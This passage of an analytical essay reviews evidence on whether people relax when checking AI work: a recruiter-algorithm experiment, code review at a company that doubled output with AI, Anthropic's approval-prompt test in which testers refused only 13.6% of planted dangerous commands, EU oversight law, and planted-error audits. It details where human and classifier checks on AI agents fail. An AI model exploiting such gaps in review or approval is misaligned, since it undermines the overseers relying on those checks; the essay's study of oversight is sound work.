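| No algorithm | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The recruiter experiment is stronger evidence than a student experiment because the recruiters screen applicants for a living, earned more if they judged well, and had little reason to think a researcher was watching how hard they tried. Random assignment also rules out the self-selection that weakens the circuit-board study.

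### Did the better algorithm make them relax?

The difference in time between the two middle groups is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison with recruiters who had no algorithm suggests a different conclusion from the paper's title. Compared with those recruiters, the group with the 85% algorithm spent 1.4 seconds less per application, with a margin of error of about 3.4 seconds either way, and the group with the 75% algorithm spent 10 seconds more. So the experiment gives clearer evidence that a doubtful algorithm slows people down than that a good one makes them relax.

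It's also unclear how recruiters with the worse algorithm spent the extra 10 seconds. They did not open detectably more of each CV. They may have thought harder about the same information, or wondered whether to believe the recommendation.

The recruiters with the near-perfect algorithm are the hardest to describe as inattentive. They knew it was right more than 99% of the time and could have earned a bigger bonus by accepting all its recommendations. Instead, they spent almost as long on each application as people working alone, and overruled the algorithm about 15% of the time, nearly always wrongly.

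### How strong is the accuracy result?

Dell'Acqua writes that he preregistered two measures of accuracy. On the simpler one, the share of correct decisions, recruiters with the worse algorithm scored one percentage point higher (p = .52). The margin of error is about three points either way, so either algorithm could have a small advantage.

The other measure also counts confidence, which recruiters rated on a five-step scale. A confident correct decision scored 10, an unconfident correct one 6, an unconfident mistake 5 and a confident mistake 1. Recruiters with the worse algorithm scored 0.21 points higher than those with the better one, with a p-value of .06, or .05 after adjusting for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications.

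People can raise this score by being more confident, without changing any of their decisions. If three-quarters of someone's decisions are right, each extra step of confidence adds a point to those and subtracts a point from the rest, for an average gain of half a point per decision. The whole gap could therefore arise if recruiters with the worse algorithm were less than half a step more confident. These slower recruiters may have been right to be more confident, but that is a weaker claim than saying they chose better candidates.

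In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. He also points out that recruiters whose algorithm was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time, so on average they intervened too much and would have done far better to accept all its advice.

Oversight, though, depends on whether people catch a machine's mistakes, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of this. When a recruiter and an algorithm disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. If "advice followed" means that the two agreed, the figures for accuracy and agreement imply the following.

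| Out of 100 applications | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm was wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Recruiter corrected it | 24 | 8 |
| Recruiter overruled correct advice | 23 | 18 |

On these figures, recruiters accepted about half of the better algorithm's mistakes and almost none of the worse one's. That would be the paper's best evidence that a good algorithm makes people check less carefully, but the first column, for the 75% algorithm, is hard to believe. Recruiters working alone got 28 applications in 100 wrong, so they could hardly have caught 24 of the algorithm's 25 errors unless those errors were unusually obvious. The reported 53% agreement is also oddly low, because recruiters who ignored the algorithm would have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. Dell'Acqua's raw data would show whether the estimate is right.

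### The theory behind the experiment

Dell'Acqua also gives a mathematical model of why a better algorithm might lead to worse decisions. The algorithm sends a signal s between 0 and 1. For a good candidate, s has the density a·s^(a−1), and for a poor one a·(1−s)^(a−1). Here a is the algorithm's precision. At a = 1 the signal is useless, and as a grows, the signal comes closer to revealing whether the candidate is good.

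A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. The recruiter can guarantee a correct decision by making an effort, which subtracts C from this payoff. The effort is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that the algorithm's advice is wrong exceeds C. This happens less often with a more precise algorithm, so the recruiter checks less often and accepts some wrong advice.

If half the candidates are good, an algorithm that is right 75% of the time has *a* = 2, and one that is right 85% of the time has *a* of about 2.74. The model gives the following results for these values.

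| Cost of effort (C) | Applications checked, 75% algorithm | Applications checked, 85% algorithm | Final errors, 75% algorithm | Final errors, 85% algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 49% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 32% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

The better algorithm reduces effort in every row, but it makes decisions worse only when checking is easy. When checking is hard, people don't check much anyway, and they gain more from the better advice than they lose by checking less. A firm's staff could therefore put in less effort and still make better decisions.

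The model also assumes that effort always leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua says he made this assumption for simplicity and that the same tension would exist without it. But the recruiters were less accurate on their own than either of the imperfect algorithms. The model fits tasks where an attentive person beats the machine, such as looking for visible cracks, much better than tasks where an attentive person is usually less accurate than the machine.

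### Limits, retellings and repeats

Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. This could bias a study of attention, but he found similar results with them included. The exclusions left 81 recruiters in the two middle groups. By Lehr's rule, a comparison of groups of about 40 can reliably detect only differences between recruiters of at least 0.63 standard deviations.

He attributes the advantage of the worse algorithm mainly to experienced recruiters, who were more willing to overrule it. But only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis were classed as less experienced, or about 12 in each of the four conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether experience matters.

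Collins also objects that the groups read different descriptions as well as different percentages. Recruiters read either that the 85% algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, or that the 75% algorithm had performed "well" and made "some". They may have responded to the wording. If so, a firm could keep people alert by describing a good algorithm more cautiously, without making it worse.

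The task was also less realistic than the sample. Recruiters don't usually judge mathematical ability alone from a few facts about someone's background, and an hour with a new algorithm can't show how they would treat one after a year. Reading scans is closer to radiologists' normal work, and in an experiment described by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, AI assessments did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's view, which helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. This suggests they had trouble combining the AI's opinion with their own, which can happen even when people try hard.

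Popular accounts of the recruiter experiment overstate its results. In an excerpt from his book *Co-Intelligence* in Big Think, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better algorithm "blindly followed" its recommendations, but they rejected about a quarter of them. In another passage, quoted by Collins, he writes that these recruiters made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. Their estimated accuracy was in fact slightly higher than that of recruiters with no AI.

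No one has directly replicated the experiment, and searches have found no version of it in a journal. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from the AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking" but still lists the paper as a 2022 working paper.

### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran a much larger experiment with AI that could contribute ideas as well as recommendations. They held one-day online workshops in 2024 for staff at Procter & Gamble, which makes household and personal-care products. Participants developed a product idea to meet a real need in their own part of the business, and the best proposals went to senior managers. The researchers preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with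 or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

The working paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses 776 people, and the later journal version analyses 791. Independent evaluators scored the solutions. AI improved performance, and individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Researchers working without AI tended to propose more technical solutions, and commercial staff more commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI.

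AI mostly improved the ideas that people started with, and did less for their ability to pick the best one. Oversight depends more on the ability to pick. When people produce better ideas with AI, that doesn't show they have become better judges of ideas.

These results also don't show whether anyone put in more or less effort. A person with AI might match a pair because the AI contributed a great deal, because the two people in the pair held back, or because the pair lost time coordinating. The quality of the final proposal doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

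People who used AI reported more positive emotions, such as excitement, and fewer negative ones, such as frustration, than people who worked alone without it. This need not conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that people's motivation dropped when they worked without ChatGPT after using it.

The workshop was also a training programme, which could have exaggerated the emotional benefit. Employees who had hoped to try AI may have been disappointed to be in a group without it, and those who got it may have enjoyed the novelty. Excitement during a workshop is also different from job satisfaction.

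Several members of the research team worked for Procter & Gamble, and the company gave money to the Harvard institute involved. The study should therefore be repeated independently, although randomisation and outside evaluators limit how much the company's interests could have biased the performance result. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote that AI matched the emotional benefits of human teamwork, but in the journal version they wrote only that it echoed some of them.

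### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a manuscript called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* seemed to provide evidence on job satisfaction that a one-day workshop can't. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described how an American company with more than 1,000 researchers introduced an AI tool. According to The Decoder, the manuscript reported that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, but that 82% of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work.

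This result was ideal for anyone worried that AI reduces motivation. It came from skilled people in real jobs, the number was memorable, and it suggested that AI could raise output while making the work less enjoyable, as the online experiments with ChatGPT also seemed to show.

MIT withdrew its support on 16 May 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), it announced that after a confidential review it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the manuscript to be withdrawn from the site hosting it and the journal considering it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists thanked in the manuscript, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

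MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy laws, so readers cannot work out which data were sound and keep the findings based on them. The 82% figure should be given no weight, even as a rough indication of how scientists feel about AI, though its withdrawal is not evidence that they are content.

By then, The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress had all cited the study, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* adds Nature and The Atlantic, and reports that the coverage repeated the claim of lower workforce happiness.

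The claim had also entered research papers. In their April 2025 working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues cited the manuscript among studies suggesting that technology can lower people's satisfaction at work. The corresponding sentence in the journal version no longer cites it. Other papers from those six months may still cite it, and a reader who finds the claim in a later review might not recognise its source.

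Without the manuscript, the field evidence on satisfaction is thin and mixed. In the one-day Procter & Gamble experiment, people working with AI were in better moods. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite early studies in which programmers liked AI coding tools that made little or no measurable difference to their work. They also cite more recent complaints from developers about having to review "an endless stream of AI slop". Perhaps people enjoy producing work with AI more than checking what it produces, but none of these studies compares the two in the same workers over time.

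### An order to double output

A study by He and colleagues looked at a software company where the amount of work to check rose very quickly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company would measure output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes are added to the main program.

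In records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of that growth would probably have happened without AI. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

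The share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. In most of the remaining reviews, a colleague approved the change without writing anything. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The company was also producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so these percentages may not mean that reviewers stopped trying. The next table combines the percentages with the growth in volume. It is approximate because the two sets of figures may not start in the same month.

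| Type of human review | Pull requests before | Pull requests in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. This looks like people spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code, which is a different problem from social loafing because reminding reviewers that they are responsible would not give them more time.

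Another comparison counts against the idea that people care less about code because a machine wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those that the company had labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. This doesn't prove that reviewers were more careful with AI-written changes, because the label wasn't assigned at random and those changes may be more complicated in ways that the adjustment misses. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers approved AI code with little scrutiny.

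Evidence from public software projects is similar in some respects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI code. For "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

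*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a more worrying pattern. Most pull requests written with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code (a formal or practical stake, not a feeling) got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. For changes written without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny. However, contributors choose which tasks to attempt with AI, and newcomers may use it for small changes that need little discussion.

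### Do reverts measure care in review?

The share of the software company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, fell slightly as output doubled. If thinner review had let through many more serious mistakes, that share should have risen. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure could miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

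A developer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a problem and decided that removing the change is easier than repairing it. The number of reverts therefore doesn't include security holes that nobody has found, or clumsy designs that stay in place and slow down later changes. Careless review could even keep the number of reverts down, because if fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer of its faults.

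AI may also have made fixing bugs more attractive. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They checked whether developers were especially likely to open a bug fix, compared with a new feature, within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code, and detected no difference. But that test can't link a particular fix to the change that caused the fault, and it excludes fixes by other developers.

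Even a complete count of the faults that reach customers would not measure how carefully people reviewed, because it also depends on how many faults authors and their AI tools introduce and how many the automated reviewers catch. Human review could have become much worse while those two improved. The reviews that disappeared may also have rarely caught anything, in which case the company lost little by dropping them.

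Written comments are better evidence of human attention, but a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, or comment on a variable's name without understanding the rest of the change. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so a developer who spent an afternoon finding a serious flaw in a colleague's code added nothing to the total.

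## How much a plan for human oversight should rely on these findings

That software company relied on people to check code that AI increasingly wrote, and many other plans for using AI do the same. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs an automated reviewer on nearly every code change, but its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says that approving a change is "still a human call". People's effort also matters in training new models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that some high-risk training environments will stay paused until someone has reviewed them by hand.

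OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product built by AI agents, where human review of code changes is optional and agents do almost all of the reviewing. The pressure to make human review optional is strong. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its programs, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will hold up AI development if people can't keep pace.

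### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the current text, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

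These duties have not started yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment also weakened a related duty, so companies that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now only have to take measures to support that understanding. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude quality control unrelated to safety, so a robot that inspects circuit boards for ordinary defects would probably not count as one.

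Awareness of over-reliance is a modest requirement. In the circuit-board study, Cymek and colleagues told the students working after the robot that they would need to find faults it had missed and remove any wrong marks. These students still found fewer of the missed faults than people working alone. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little, but it evidently didn't close the gap.

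The Act also requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but it doesn't require anyone to declare how many of the system's errors human overseers catch.

### What a slacker second check lets through

The robot study provides figures for a worked example. The robot missed 5 of 96 faults (5.2%). People working alone caught about 85% of those five, and people working after the robot caught 66%. The middle column of the table applies these rates to 10,000 faults.

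| Second check | Undetected faults | Undetected if people can't see 40% of the robot's misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 521 | 521 |
| Catches 85%, like people working alone | 78 | 255 |
| Catches 75.5%, half the reported effect | 128 | 285 |
| Catches 66%, the full reported effect | 177 | 315 |

If the full effect is real, the inspector's slackening more than doubles the share of faults that nobody finds, from 0.8% to 1.8%. But the slack inspector still catches 344 of the 521 faults that the robot misses, or about two-thirds.

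Half the reported effect is a better planning assumption, because the original comparison was borderline and published effects tend to shrink in replications. At that size, slackening raises the number of undetected faults by about 60%, and the human check catches three-quarters of the faults the robot misses.

### When people and machines miss the same things

The middle column assumes that people can see the faults the robot misses. That was true in the experiment because the researchers chose which faults to leave unmarked. A real vision system is more likely to miss faint or unusual faults, which people may also struggle to see.

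Suppose the machine misses a share m of all faults, people cannot see a share b of those misses however hard they look, and they catch a share c of the rest. The share of faults that nobody finds is then

m × (1 − (1 − b) × c)

The last column of the table sets b at 40%, an invented figure. Even a fully attentive checker then leaves 255 faults undetected, more than a slack checker leaves when there are no shared blind spots. Slackening also matters less, adding 60 undetected faults instead of 99. A firm in this position would gain more from a second check that works differently, such as an electrical test, than from a more attentive checker.

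A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows how large this problem can be. By default, the tool used to ask users to approve each command before running it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky, now does most of this checking. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

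The published counts also show how much the testers' mistakes overlapped with the classifier's. Testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16 of the 116. So the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, though a few tricky commands that came up repeatedly could have produced much of the overlap.

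Requiring both checks to pass would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. The human check would have removed only about one in twenty of the classifier's misses, whereas even a slack human check removed two-thirds of the machine's misses in the robot study. The real reduction might be smaller still, because the testers had no classifier to rely on, and someone who knew that a classifier had already passed a command might check it even less carefully.

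People and machines don't always miss the same errors. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past capable engineers and caused earlier incidents on its website.

Anthropic ran the approval test to support a change to its own product. The comparison also favours the classifier, because every planted command was dangerous and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier would interrupt harmless work. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. But a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that routine approval is probably a poor safeguard even after allowing for these problems.

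The test is much weaker evidence of social loafing. It had no comparison group of people who approved a human colleague's commands or worked alone, so it can't show that an AI made anyone try less. Testers may have missed the command because dangerous ones were rare, because they trusted Claude, or because they didn't understand what the command would do.

### Approving prompts and reviewing code

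Research on human groups suggests in which oversight jobs people are most likely to loaf. The next table compares two of these jobs on the conditions that matter most in that research or in the Collective Effort Model.

| Condition | Approving routine prompts | Reviewing complex code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation potential | Low: nobody looks at a single approval unless something goes wrong | Moderate: colleagues see who approved a change and what they wrote, but not what they overlooked |
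| Redundancy | High: nearly every command is safe, and a classifier may screen the same ones | Moderate: tests and AI reviewers look for the same bugs, but the person may know best what the code is for |
| Task value | Low: the prompt interrupts the work the person cares about | Higher for someone who will have to maintain the code, lower where the firm rewards only output |
| Partner's skill | Very high on routine commands | High and rising |

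Approving routine prompts has every condition that encourages loafing, and it encourages complacency because the machine is nearly always right. The laboratory findings should therefore apply best to this task, whichever of the two explains them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

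People engage more when they have something of their own to add. The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. This fits the finding in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, that people typically decide most of what to do while Claude decides most of how to do it. A person's opinion of a plan adds information because only they know what they want. But the rejection rates don't measure how carefully people read. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do, and rejecting a plan may just mean preferring another approach.

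Whether others can judge their work may also affect what people choose to check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the classifier approve everything in his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. Other people will see those reviews under his name, so his contribution is identifiable, as people's contributions were in the experiments where loafing disappeared. Kai is only one engineer, though, and he may equally have been thinking of the trouble a bad review could cause his colleagues.

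Complex code review is harder to predict, and it involves more than one kind of task. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken a live service's login system. The automated reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. Approving a change like that resembles approving a prompt. With a thousand-line change, though, a reviewer can try hard and still not understand it. We can learn little about that kind of failure from the loafing experiments, because pulling a rope or spotting a cracked capacitor doesn't require people to work out what someone else intended.

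European law also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The system's logs must record who they were. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

People might loaf when two of them check the same match, but it should help that the logs make each checker identifiable and that the word "separately" suggests the second checker shouldn't simply sign off the first one's decision. In Cymek's image-search experiments, second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors only when they could see a partner's marks. An organisation that wants two real checks should therefore hide the first answer from the second person. Both people still start from the match the machine suggested, so a lookalike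 could fool them both.

### Two ways to be wrong

A planner who ignores real slackening will think the system is safer than it is. In the worked example with the half-sized effect, 50 more faults per 10,000 would escape than the planner expects, and the inspection records wouldn't show them. If the planner instead assumes slackening that isn't there, the planner will spend money on extra checks, annoy careful staff, or remove people from a job they were doing well.

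How much precaution is worthwhile depends far more on the cost of an escaped fault than on whether the psychological findings hold. Suppose there is an even chance that the half-sized effect is real, and that some precaution would remove it entirely. The precaution would then prevent 25 escaped faults per 10,000 on average. If each escaped fault costs $100 to fix, the precaution is worth up to $2,500. If each costs $100,000, it is worth up to $2.5 million. Lowering the chance that the effect is real from 50% to 30% reduces these figures by 40%, while the difference in the cost of a fault changes them a thousandfold.

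A toy factory could reasonably wait for better studies. Someone overseeing an AI system that could delete a hospital's records should assume that people will try less, because being wrong about that would do little harm compared with wrongly assuming that they will stay careful.

Some precautions work however attentive people are. In auto mode, for example, Anthropic's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Limits like these are a better defence against irreversible harm than relying on an estimate of how attentive people will be.

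A firm can also go too far in planning for people to slacken, by concluding that they add nothing. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users chose which mode to work in, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work people did in each mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may well be more careful there than the paid testers were, but the test didn't cover such changes.

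### Remedies for different causes

A remedy for lost motivation may not help someone who trusts the AI too much or has no time to check its work. Organisations often start by naming the person responsible, perhaps because this costs almost nothing. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that the AI's findings alone should neither approve nor block a code change, and that a designated owner of the code should have to approve it. This makes clear who is answerable, but Anthropic offers no evidence that it makes owners read more carefully.

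The evidence is better for a stronger version, in which people expect someone to see how well they did and not just whose name is on the form. Pairs in Cymek's automation-monitoring study largely stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback, and employees did better in groups when their firm posted individual results. A name alone may add little, because the students who worked after the robot already felt responsible.

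A natural remedy for complacency is to let people see the machine fail, for example by planting errors. The document-checking study suggests that people keep checking when they have seen a partner make mistakes. But seeing mistakes can also make people distrust good advice, or slow them down with no clear gain in accuracy, as seems to have happened to the recruiters with the least accurate algorithm.

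The fake weapons that airports insert into luggage X-rays are planted errors of this kind. They should help screeners, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. But a screener's score on fake weapons doesn't measure how many real ones get through, and nobody can count the real ones that everyone missed. Airports have used planted images for a long time, which shows that the method is practical but is only indirect evidence that it makes screeners better at finding real threats.

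A plan may also have to include many planted errors. In the robot study, people working after the robot had five unmarked faults to find in 320 images. To raise that to one image in ten, a factory would have to plant 27 more. Even that might not be enough, because one in ten counted as rare in the experiment that linked missed targets to mind wandering. A handful of planted errors a week can measure how well people check, but will probably do little to offset the effect of errors being rare.

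Overload requires a different remedy, because neither blame nor test errors will give a reviewer more time. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, uses figures from GitClear, a firm that analyses software development, to argue that programmers now generate about four times as much code but deliver roughly a tenth more value. People then have to review all that code. Reviewers at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output seem to have run out of time in this way.

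Anthropic's approval test is consistent with overload too. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could come from fatigue, or from growing trust after dozens of harmless commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the people who had seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. An experiment that gave some people fewer prompts, and counted how many dangerous commands they caught, would be much stronger evidence for cutting the workload.

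Filtering can both reduce a reviewer's workload and make errors less rare among the commands they review. Suppose 100 commands out of 100,000 are dangerous, and a classifier sends a person 89% of those along with 1% of the safe ones. The person then sees about 1,090 commands instead of 100,000, and about one in twelve is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. But the other 11 dangerous commands never reach a person. Claude Code works a little differently. When the classifier blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer route, and the tool goes back to manual approval only after repeated blocks.

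An automated reviewer can take over some of the reading. After Anthropic introduced one, the share of its code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. But the reviewer writes comments itself, so we can't tell from these figures whether engineers now read code more closely or leave the reading to the reviewer.

### Measuring how much reviewers catch

The catch rates in these studies range from 13.6% for dangerous commands to 85% for cracked capacitors and scratches. Because the rates differ so much between tasks, a plan that depends on a human check needs the catch rate for that particular check, not a general figure for human attention.

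Ordinary records won't be enough to tell whether people are checking an AI's work carefully. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, which could mean that the findings are that accurate or that engineers accept some of them without checking. The rate at which staff correct Claude or take over from it has fallen for a year, which could mean that Claude's work has improved or that staff are paying less attention. Anthropic counts a session as successful if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly accomplished the task without needing corrections. That model may notice some errors the user missed, but the success rate could still rise just because users stopped correcting mistakes.

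Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the organisation knows the right answer. The approval test shows that the method can be safe in software, since the test changed only the text on the screen and could never run the dangerous command. Planting bugs in code under review would need more care, because the organisation would have to remove every bug before the code went live, including the ones nobody noticed.

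Estimating a catch rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 planted errors. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 85% from one of 66%, for instance before and after a firm introduces an AI system, takes about 80 in each period. A single reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true rate from about 49% to 94%, so a manager who disciplined individuals over a few misses would mostly be punishing bad luck. Planted errors are therefore much better for judging a whole process than for ranking the people in it.

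The main objection to testing reviewers is that they behave differently when someone tests them, and the shouting experiments support this. An announced test on a single afternoon would then measure how well people can check rather than how well they usually do, so a plan should treat its result as an upper limit. The result can still be informative if reviewers catch few problems, as when testers who knew they were being evaluated approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

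Planting unannounced errors in ordinary work gives a closer estimate of how often reviewers catch errors day to day, but staff will eventually find out. Once they know that any item might be a test, they may become more careful. That would be a problem for a scientist studying how people behave when unobserved, but it benefits an employer as long as the testing continues and the planted errors look like real ones. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors, their scores will rise while real errors still get through.

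An organisation can check this using past reviews, because nobody can now change how carefully they did them. It can take a random sample of changes that people approved and have specialists, or a different AI system, examine them again in depth. Anthropic's retrospective analysis did something similar, but it started from bugs that had caused incidents, so it left out any that hadn't yet done damage. A random sample would include some of those, but the check would still miss any that the second examiners also failed to notice.
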